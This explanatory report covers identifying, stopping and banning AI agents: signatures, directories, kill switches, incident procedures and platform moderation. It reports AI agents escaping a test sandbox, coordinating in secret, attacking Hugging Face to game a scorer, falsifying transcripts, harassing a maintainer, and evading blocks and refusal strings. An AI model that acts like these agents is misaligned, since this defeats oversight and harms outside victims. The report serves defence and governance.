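Most website operators don't know the purchasing manager and would be satisfied to know which company's agent is visiting. Visiting programs have traditionally given their name in a line of text, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major (2026) set out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, adds a digital signature. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes three steps: the company behind the agent publishes a public key at a fixed web address, the agent signs parts of each request with the private key, and the website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

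A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds that company's key. No outside body issues the key, so anyone with a domain name can produce valid signatures. If the procurement agent's vendor signs for all its customers, the marketplace learns the vendor's name but not the manufacturer's.

The signature doesn't even prove that an AI agent sent the request, because a simple script could use the same key. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) tested a reading puzzle that should be easy for a language model but hard for a script. Eight models got 96.5% of the answers right, using an average of 1,647 tokens. Such a test could help a service keep out low-effort automated junk, but it doesn't show who is responsible for the agent.

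Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs its agents' requests, that Amazon's AgentCore service does so by default, and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check the signatures, but it describes the method as niche on the open web. Google signs only some requests from some agents, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* notes that Google advises websites to keep using older methods, such as checking internet addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had planned to complete the main specification by April 2026, but it was still a draft in September.

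A website therefore can't treat a missing signature as a sign of abuse. Unsigned agents mostly face the checks that sites already use for unknown traffic, and some avoid even those by looking like human visitors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found six agents that present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

### Directories of agents

Since anyone can sign, websites also need to know which signers to trust. Cloudflare keeps a directory of more than 800 bots and agents, which Biometric Update says receives about 50 applications a week. To be verified, an agent must identify itself securely, behave as its maker claims and avoid abuse. Cloudflare generally advises websites to admit verified agents, and each site decides what to do about the others.

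A listing can go out of date as an agent changes. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) announced ongoing checks on whether listed bots follow websites' rules and slow down when told to.

Companies can keep internal directories too. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, a technical specification, requires that every agent have a human sponsor and that access be denied whenever an identity check fails. An auditor at the manufacturer could use such a directory to find the person in charge of the procurement agent, and security staff could disable the agent's identity there. The marketplace can't see the directory, so it would still have to ask the manufacturer.

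### Payment checks on shopping agents

Companies are developing their own protocols for payments made by agents, and *Provable Authority* describes three. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate that contains a fingerprint of the transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant confirm which agent it is dealing with, and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout. A merchant may have to support more than one of these protocols.

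If the manager had signed a mandate to pay 4,900 euros only to the supplier's confirmed account, the stray payment would have failed the check because it went to a different account. A broad mandate that let the agent choose the account would have allowed it.

Without a mandate, an agent can enter the customer's card number, and the shop may see an ordinary purchase. If the customer later denies approving it, the shop has little evidence either way. Biometric Update cites a survey of 2,026 American adults in which 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud, although websites currently bear most of the cost. A paper published by the American Arbitration Association argues that this kind of trade needs ways to establish identity, record agreements and resolve disputes, as well as a working payment system.

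### Lost anonymity and stolen identities

A lasting identifier makes an agent easier to hold to account, but also easier to track. If the procurement agent used the same identifier with every supplier, suppliers could share records to learn what the manufacturer buys and from whom. Chan, Kolt and colleagues liken this to the cookies that track people across websites, and warn that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add that reduced anonymity could hinder whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

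They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The marketplace would know that a real company operated the agent without knowing which one. This seems a good compromise for routine business, but the intermediary's files would attract thieves, and somebody has to decide who may demand a name.

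Criminals can also steal an identity. A thief with the manufacturer's private key could send spam in its name and get the manufacturer banned. Some newer tokens require a fresh signature at each use, so a copied token is useless without the key, but this doesn't help if the key is stolen too. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes adding biometric checks on the operator and cryptographic proof of which program is running. These would make impersonation harder but require collecting more personal data. Investigators should treat an identifier as a lead and look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

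### Gatekeeping by large companies

Anyone can implement Web Bot Auth, but a signature is more useful if Cloudflare recognises the signer. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that companies have to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes entries that become inactive. A manufacturer that built its own agent for 400 payments a month might never qualify, however well the agent behaved.

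Cloudflare replies in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that it builds on open standards and is "one option, not the whole stack". That is true of the technology, but the company's defaults affect many websites. Since 15 September, new customers' sites have blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements, under a policy announced in Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026). Site owners can change the setting, though many people keep the default. The IETF has told its working group to consider the burden on websites and bots and the effect on the web's openness.

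Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict requirements filter out organisations with few resources as well as untrustworthy ones, and that employees whose agents are refused tend to move to unmonitored channels. A seal of approval can also go to the wrong applicants. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

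### Cheap new identities

Banning an agent from a marketplace deters its operator only if a new identity costs more than it earns before the next ban. Suppose a spammer's agent earns 2 cents per message and the marketplace usually bans it after 5,000 messages, so each account brings in 100 euros. If a new domain name and phone number cost 10 euros, the spammer makes 90 euros per account and has reason to open another after each ban.

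The marketplace could lower the earnings by, for example, limiting new accounts to 200 messages until they had completed some genuine orders. Each account would then bring in 4 euros, less than it cost. Honest newcomers would face the same limit.

A service can also make returning harder by accepting only identities that are difficult to obtain twice, such as a government document or a company registration. A spammer would then have to buy or borrow other people's identities. This is the most effective protection against repeated returns, but it also does the most damage to anonymity, because people are easy to track when they can't replace their identities. Where identities are easy to obtain, fake accounts can do serious harm. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

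### Identity only for risky actions

These drawbacks are a good argument against demanding full identification for everything an agent does. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would focus identification on large payments and contact with people, and let agents without identifiers use other services. Otsuka and colleagues also favour strong checks only at high-risk points.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which runs the World ID system for proving that someone is a real person, published a proposal along these lines in November 2026. Websites would choose among four levels of user identification: none, one that lasts for a session, one that lasts for an account, and one that stays with a person everywhere. Both companies sell related products, so they have an interest in its success, but the levels are useful whoever supplies the technology. The marketplace might apply them as follows:

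| Action | Identity required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public offers | None, with a speed limit | A single visit does little harm |
| Requesting many price calculations | Session | The marketplace can end one session without affecting the vendor's other customers |
| Messaging suppliers or placing small orders | Account | A supplier can report the sender, and a good record has some value |
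| Placing large orders or changing bank details | Verified company, with signed permission from a named person | Losses are large and hard to recover |

Under the proposal, the company behind an agent would also have to act when a website reported an abusive user. In the Ezra example, the bank could report the client who was guessing passwords and keep serving the other three. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it verifies an agent, but has given no date.

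If the marketplace demanded a verified company only for orders above 5,000 euros, an agent could avoid this check by splitting a 6,200-euro order in two. The limit should apply to an account's total over a week or a month, and the marketplace should watch for several new accounts that send goods to the same address. Light checks on low-risk actions also mean that some nuisance agents will remain anonymous. The marketplace might never find out who operates an agent that copies every public price, but it can at least slow the agent down.

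## Stopping an agent inside one organisation

The manufacturer runs its own procurement agent and can switch it off without asking anybody, but that may not be enough. Suppose a supplier phones to ask why its 4,900 euros never arrived, and a clerk sees that the money went to a different account. If the clerk closes the harness, the payment token stays valid, another copy of the agent may still be processing a second batch, and a scheduled job may restart the agent later. The clerk also doesn't know whether the agent made a mistake or someone hijacked it.

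### The ten federal practices

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 cover most of what the manufacturer has to do next. The National Law Review groups them into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents as little access as possible, build a fast way to stop them, hold drills |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor the model, harness, host and network; keep agents away from the monitors, and attack the monitors to test them |
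| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence; shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies and check the controls before restarting |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

The agencies' practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Commentators in the National Law Review still expect them to become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. The practices cover control incidents, which exclude hijackings, but the manufacturer can follow the same steps for a hijacking.

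### The procedure

1. Confirm. The clerk compares the payment service's statement with the supplier file, which takes a few minutes and doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. The federal practices recommend that people verify key facts, and that any AI model used for cross-checking come from a different family.
2. Halt the model's output. The harness stops calling the model, or the vendor suspends the account. Payments already on their way will continue.
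3. Cancel credentials. The payment service revokes the token, and IT staff remove the agent's access to the mailbox and the accounting system. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends a separate key for each agent. If the procurement agent shared a key with the payroll software, revoking it would stop the payroll too.
4. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs. IT staff pause similar agents and look for anything that could start the agent again, such as a timed job or an account it created.
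5. Change any secrets the agent could read. If the mailbox contained the password to a supplier's portal, someone should change it even if there is no sign that the agent used it.
6. Preserve evidence. The manufacturer copies the logs, instructions, stored memory and original invoice, along with any tool calls the harness refused, before anyone rebuilds the system.
7. Notify those affected. The bank comes first because it may still be able to recall the transfer. The supplier and the vendor need to know too, as does anyone whose confidential data the agent may have exposed.
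8. Restart only after checks. The manufacturer runs the same invoice through a test copy and confirms that the repaired system blocks the payment. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal document also asks operators to check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and to resume only if senior leadership accepts the risk.

For an agent that moves money, two people should carry out steps 2 and 3 at the same time. Copying evidence can begin as soon as the agent stops. The usual advice for retiring an agent would destroy the evidence about a misbehaving one, though it makes sense for an obsolete one. A security director quoted by IT Brew, for example, recommends cleaning up until it is almost as if the agent had never existed.

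### What each switch reaches

Three products show how much the meaning of "kill switch" varies. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, which covers its own research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an ID, and that the software producing the model's output checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After someone cancels a job, its output stops within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests.

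The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if the research job's code is faulty. If Control Room itself fails, no job gets any output. An agent therefore can't escape by disabling the switch, but a breakdown could halt all the research that depends on it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the cancelled job may keep running without the model. A program the agent has already started could therefore keep copying files.

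CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sells a kill switch to businesses that use AI agents. In its press release, it promises that the switch will terminate an agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the customer's network. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports a narrower product at launch, which could block an agent's access to models through a gateway. Controls over individual computers, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still in development.

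Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a third approach, in which an administrator disables the agent's entry in the company directory. The administrator can disable one agent or the template behind a group of agents, or apply a policy that blocks all agent identities. A disabled agent can't obtain new tokens. Some older agents are registered as ordinary applications, so that policy wouldn't block them.

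| | Control Room | CrowdStrike's switch at launch | Microsoft's disabling of identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | OpenAI | The customer's security staff | The customer's IT administrators |
| What it stops | Model output for one job | Model access through the gateway | New tokens for one, several or all agents |
| What may continue | Programs already started | Programs already started; models reached by another route | The agent itself; tokens already issued |
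| Delay | Up to 35 seconds | No figure in the announcement | Up to the remaining life of a token, unless services check for cancellation |

The manufacturer rents its model, so it can't use Control Room. It could use a gateway switch and disable the agent's identities, but neither would cancel a token that the payment service had issued, so it also needs an emergency contact there. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop said that revoking credentials needs more attention.

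### How much an agent can do before the stop takes effect

An agent that acts every two seconds takes about 17 more actions in 35 seconds. If the stop only blocks new tokens, the agent can continue until its current token expires, taking up to 150 more actions with a five-minute token or 1,800 with a one-hour token. If the stop comes at a random point in the token's life, the agent takes on average half as many, 75 or 900.

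The general formula is:

Further actions = number of agents × delay ÷ time per action

For 700 agents, a delay of 35 seconds allows about 12,000 actions, and a full hour allows 1.26 million.

Tokens that expire sooner reduce the damage, but an agent with five-minute tokens has to renew them 288 times a day, and it stops working soon after the service that issues them breaks down. The payment service could instead check before every transfer whether anyone has cancelled the token, which would remove most of the delay but add one lookup per transfer. The harm also depends more on what the agent does than on how many actions it takes. An agent could read 1,800 public web pages without hurting anybody, but a single payment could empty an account. A daily limit at the payment service protects the manufacturer even if the agent is slow to stop.

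### The Hugging Face break-in

Noticing a problem can take much longer than any of these delays. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored in order to trick the scorer.

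According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained their answers, and the attack did not improve their scores. Hugging Face and others still had to deal with stolen credentials and copied data.

METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale.

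OpenAI's technical report and its summary show that the company had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the security tests | On-call staff advised that the tests did not have to stop |
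| 5 July | A service that the agents were misusing had broken down | It took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | It began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

By 8 July, one day after the restart, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about without understanding that the agents were working together. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase their messages. The federal practices now recommend replaying earlier activity before a restart, and doing so here might have shown that the repair was incomplete.

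The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, largely with AI tools, and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI had not known about the breach for about a week.

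OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, about eight days after the first theft of Hugging Face's internal credentials on 11 July. Control Room's maximum delay is 35 seconds, so reducing it to zero, as OpenAI hopes to do, would have made almost no difference.

Shutting everything down took several more days. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all jobs using the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. Agents running a different model had also regained administrator access on 19 July, using key material they found left over from the earlier activity.

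OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Someone also has to act on the alert, which did not happen in June.

A second case, in September, shows the same weakness. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that an internal research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. An agent taking one action every two seconds could take about 4,500 actions in that time. Control Room should prevent the technical part of that failure.

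### Late notice to outside victims

Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga co-founder who criticised the federal definition of a control incident, also argues in TechRadar that the practices neglect outside victims. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October 2026, and Parnes estimates that about half affected an outside party. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the victims Parnes lists was doing either at the time.

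Parnes gives three examples of how long victims may have to wait. Anthropic says a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. These periods end at different points (detection, notice and confirmation), so they can't be used to rank the companies.

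These cases show why victims need to keep their own logs for longer. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. A victim that first heard of an incident after 72 days would have 18 days left to save the earliest entries, and one that heard after 84 days would have six. One that heard after four months would already have lost them. Keeping logs for 180 days would have preserved those entries in all three cases.

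The criticism is only partly fair. Practice 8 tells operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But the practice is voluntary, so a victim can't enforce it. The victim may also have urgent work of its own, because the document tells the operator to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves the victim to cancel any access it gave the agent. Parnes also points out that the recommended monitoring leaves out identity systems, where a victim could see an agent using a token or gaining new permissions.

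A supplier that receives a warning about the manufacturer's agent should therefore cancel the agent's access to its portal, look for new accounts or changed bank details, and save its own logs. It shouldn't wait for the manufacturer to finish its investigation. NIST plans further guidance, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says it will cover incidents involving autonomous agents.

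### The cost of a false alarm

An operator could respond to late detection by stopping its agents at the slightest suspicion. Whether that makes sense depends on how much a stop costs compared with the loss it could prevent. If a morning without the procurement agent costs 100 euros in extra work, and letting a hijacked agent continue would cost 5,000 euros, a stop is worthwhile when the chance that the agent has been hijacked is above 2% (100/5,000).

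Stopping an agent at every alarm can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose the agent misbehaves on one of 250 working days a year, and the monitor detects 90% of bad days but raises an alarm on 5% of good ones. The manufacturer can expect about 13 alarms a year, of which an average of 0.9 will be real. Stopping the agent at every alarm would cost about 1,300 euros a year and prevent an expected loss of 4,500 euros. If each stop also halted the factory's ordering and cost 2,000 euros, the yearly cost would be almost 27,000 euros, far more than the loss prevented.

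The manufacturer can limit the disruption by stopping only part of the agent's work. It might hold all payments to new accounts while the agent continues to read invoices and match orders. Saul (2026), who leads Amazon Web Services' response team for customer incidents, advises companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and what harm doing nothing would cause. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns in its guidance that organisations that can't see what an AI system is doing may suspend far more than necessary.

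OpenAI's response to the July incident shows that a broad stop can be expensive and delay research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that some of the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold after the two-week pause. OpenAI has said that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new safety monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as generating the output being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

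Stopping one agent can also break others. Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities may cause existing agents and some of its own products to fail, and may lead teams to build agents under generic identities that are harder to recognise. It recommends first testing a blocking policy in a mode that only reports what it would block, and an operator has to run that test before an emergency.

Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to dismiss real ones. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often Control Room stops a job or how many of those stops were mistakes, so outsiders can't tell whether it has found a good balance.

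### Who may order a stop

OpenAI twice failed to stop in time, in June and September, partly because of problems with authority. The company now plans to define who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, its monitoring system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is sensible because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of a longer discussion. However, an agent that acts every two seconds could still take 900 actions in those 30 minutes.

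Software can react faster than people. An authorised administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's kill switch, while TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a rival product from Trust3 AI that can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls too low. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

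Automatic stops suit rules that a program can check with certainty. The manufacturer's harness can suspend payments as soon as the agent requests one to an unconfirmed account, since a mistaken suspension does little harm and a person can quickly reverse it. An unusual pattern of orders is harder to interpret, so a person needs to judge it. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Parnes says the hard part is identifying in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did.

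More people should be able to stop an agent than to restart it. A mistaken stop usually wastes a few hours of work, while a mistaken restart can repeat the original loss, as OpenAI found in July. The manufacturer could let any clerk in the finance department suspend payments, but require both the finance director and the head of IT to approve a restart. The finance director shouldn't decide alone, because being responsible for late payments gives that person a reason to restart early.

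Each shift also needs someone who has the necessary passwords and knows the payment service's emergency number. The manufacturer can check its arrangements by staging a wrong payment in a test account, without warning the clerks, and measuring the time until the payment service rejects the agent's token.

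## Banning an agent from a platform

The marketplace where the manufacturer's agent sends 300 suppliers the same question every morning has none of those passwords. It doesn't run the harness or pay for the model, and it has no authority over the manufacturer's clerks. It controls only the agent's account and the terms the manufacturer accepted when opening the account.

### Six steps

To stop the messages, the marketplace would go through six steps:

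1. Detect. Suppliers complain, or software notices 300 identical messages within ten minutes.
2. Attribute. The marketplace finds out which account sent the messages and which company is behind it. It saves the messages and sign-in records before it does anything the operator would notice.
3. Decide. A moderator compares the messages with the published rule against bulk mail and picks the mildest measure that would work. Switching off only the account's messages would let the manufacturer's staff go on placing orders.
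4. Block. The marketplace applies the measure, cancels any tokens it issued to the agent, and tells the manufacturer which messages broke which rule.
5. Hear an appeal. Someone who didn't make the decision reviews it, using the manufacturer's explanation and any logs it offers.
6. Watch for a return. The marketplace looks for new accounts with the same company number, bank account or delivery address.

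The marketplace can do all this without the manufacturer's help, but it can't make the manufacturer turn the agent off.

### Detecting an agent that works at human speed

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on subjects such as AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account replied that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude refuse to continue, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

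Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. Its broader policy against AI-generated text came on 20 March, after the block, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026). Some editors thought an older rule against "bot-like editing" covered agents. Others pointed out that an agent can cause trouble without editing quickly or in large volumes. TomWikiAssist had worked at about the pace of a person, so a speed limit designed for ordinary bots would not have caught it.

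The editors relied on writing style, and then on the agent's own admission, to identify the agent. On 19 March they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which admitted nothing, ignored warnings and hid where it was connecting from. They caught that one too, but nobody knows how many others they have missed.

X, the social network, announced in February 2026 that it would suspend accounts that no human operates. This rule is hard to apply to the manufacturer's agent, which has a human operator who chose its task and can stop it, although no person types its messages. A platform with such a rule needs to tell users whether setting up an agent counts as operating the account, or whether a person has to approve each post.

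A platform also has to avoid suspending people by mistake. Suppose it has a million accounts, of which unauthorised agents run 10,000, and its detector flags 90% of the agents and 1% of the people. Suspending every flagged account would remove 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of the people, the platform would still suspend 990 of them, about a tenth of all suspensions. The platform could first ask each flagged account to prove that a person is present. That would spare most of the people, but also any agent whose operator was willing to respond.

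### Working out who is responsible

Less than a week after blocking TomWikiAssist, an editor asked it what its purpose was, in case it was still running. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss an account's conduct. The agent answered a day later and gave the full name of its supposed operator. This put the editors in a difficult position, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' identities and a model can produce a wrong name, which might lead a platform to accuse a stranger.

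When another editor posted the refusal string again, it had no effect. An editor then found evidence in the agent's public code history that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If so, the operator kept the agent running after Wikipedia blocked it and may have made it harder to stop.

There is much less evidence about who chose what the agent wrote. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent said it had chosen its own topics, but its account can't settle the question. The person believed to be the operator had not replied to The Wikipedian by the time it published its article. Some editors suspected that a human was posing as an agent. One of them said this made no difference to what Wikipedia should do. That is true of the block, but it would matter to any claim against the operator.

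The case of MJ Rathbun raised the same question in February. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account named MJ Rathbun. The agent behind the account then published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's post on his blog The Shamblog, analyses the agent's public activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work.

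The records show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept up this activity by hand, so the records are good evidence that it was automated.

The public records are weaker evidence about who wanted the post. The operator could have told the agent on Tuesday to hit back at anyone who rejected its code, or sent it a single message seven hours later, and the records would look the same. Shambaugh accepts that they leave this open. They also can't show where the operator lived, because much of the agent's activity was in response to other people, and its busiest hours probably reflect when those people were active.

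In a later comment, the agent said its operator had advised it not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers. The same comment suggested that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives it little weight.

Shambaugh suggested a better way for an operator to come forward. The operator would privately send Shambaugh a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the account without revealing their name. A platform could use the same test before discussing a ban with someone who claims to run an agent, though the test would only prove that the person controls the account now, not that they wrote the agent's earlier instructions. The operator of MJ Rathbun later came forward.

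Shambaugh argues that the post is worrying whether or not the operator ordered it. If the operator did, agents make harassment easy to carry out and hard to trace. If nobody did, the software attacked a person who was blocking its task. A platform could reasonably ban the agent in either case, but the difference would matter to a court deciding whether the operator had acted deliberately or carelessly.

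### What remains after a ban

After the second attempt to stop it, TomWikiAssist posted a complaint on its talk page accusing the editors of incivility, harassment and personal attacks. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked an uninvolved editor to do so. Wikipedia then removed its access to the talk page.

After it was blocked, the agent wrote about the dispute on a blog hosted by GitHub and on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. On the blog, it described the block as fair but the editors as hostile, and didn't mention its own complaint.

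Other agents that platforms or individuals turned away in 2026 kept many of their outlets too:

| Agent | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist | Wikipedia blocked its account, then its talk page | The operator, the code, a blog and MoltBook |
| MJ Rathbun | A maintainer rejected its code | The operator, a blog and access to other software projects |
| An agent on a Mastodon server | The administrator suspended its account | The operator, email and other servers |
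| iLands agents | Recipients could unsubscribe | The agents, their email tool and all other recipients |

A ban removes an agent's account, but the operator can copy the agent's instructions and memory files to a new account in minutes. The platform should therefore ban the operator and state that the ban covers any agent the operator runs. Identifiers for agents would make a returning agent easier to recognise, as long as the operator couldn't easily obtain a new identifier.

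Some platforms can't ban an agent from their whole network. Mastodon, for example, is social networking software that thousands of organisations and volunteers run on their own servers. According to Mastodon's documentation, a moderator's decision applies only to their own server. An agent suspended from one server can apply to join another, unless the servers share their decisions.

### Many agents writing to one person

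iLands is a service on which people create agents that look for paid work online. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes how its agents emailed journalists, lawyers and academics to offer services such as checking an article's facts for $20. The agents could use their earnings to pay for the computing they needed to keep running. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports more than a dozen such emails to one freelance writer in three days. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness, received about 40 in a week.

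The founder of iLands apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that finding. Even if it is correct, iLands gave its agents access to email and a need to earn money, so it could have foreseen that many of them would write to the same people.

iLands added a link that lets recipients unsubscribe from its emails. It also said it was reviewing limits on sending and ways to prevent several agents from contacting the same person. The second measure matters more. If 40 different agents each wrote to Sebo once, a limit of one email per agent would not have stopped any of them, whereas a limit of one email per recipient across all agents would have stopped 39. Only iLands can apply such a limit reliably, because it can see all its agents' outgoing mail. A recipient's email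 provider can block everything from the company's domain, but this would also block any message the recipient wanted.

### Appeals from agents

On 7 September 2026, jaz (2026), an administrator of the Welsh Mastodon server toot.wales, described an agent that had appealed against its suspension. In its appeal, the agent denied each of the activities that the server's policy prohibited, such as copying content from elsewhere and posting hashtags automatically. It also emailed the server's help line.

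This case is best treated as separate from iLands, because nothing in the post connects the agent to it. The iLands emails were spreading at about the same time, but any agent with a web browser and an email account could have read the policy and sent an appeal.

If the policy prohibited only those activities, the agent's objection was reasonable. Servers differ on whether they accept labelled bots, so a server that doesn't want AI agents should explicitly ban them in its rules. The moderator then only has to establish whether an agent runs the account, without arguing about hashtags.

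An agent can write an appeal in seconds, but a volunteer might need 15 minutes to review it, so a hundred appeals would take 25 hours. Mastodon limits users to one appeal per decision, which they must submit within 20 days. For agents, a platform could also require the appeal to come from the operator. The manufacturer's purchasing manager could explain why the agent messaged 300 suppliers and promise to change its settings, and the marketplace could hold the manufacturer to that promise.

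### Wrongful bans

Platforms shouldn't make appeals so difficult that people can't correct mistakes. Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion for supposed fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and ruled out another review. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that the ban was wrongful, that an automated system rejected the appeal, and that thousands of other people had similar experiences.

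Even if Meta's AI now makes fewer mistakes than human moderators, as the company says, that doesn't justify automating appeals, because a second AI of the same kind would probably repeat many of the first one's errors.

A vague notice can also lead a user to repeat an offence unknowingly. In *Appeal*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes losing access to an AI service and blaming OpenClaw, which the user had connected to a Google account. The user stopped using OpenClaw, appealed and regained access in three days, but Google then suspended the account again. The user now believes the real cause was a different add-on, which had been sending automatic messages in the background. This is only the user's version of events, but a notice that gave the times and type of the offending requests might have prevented the second suspension.

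The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to give reasons for a suspension and accept complaints about it for at least six months. They may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. These rights belong to people and companies, so the manufacturer could use them but its agent could not.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the cases so far, the banned agents had their own accounts. A shopping agent usually works through its customer's account, and the shop wants to exclude the agent without losing the customer. Amazon has this problem with Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can search for products and buy them.

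In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also accused Perplexity of hiding its assistant's identity. Amazon tried to block the assistant technically, but this did not work for long. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

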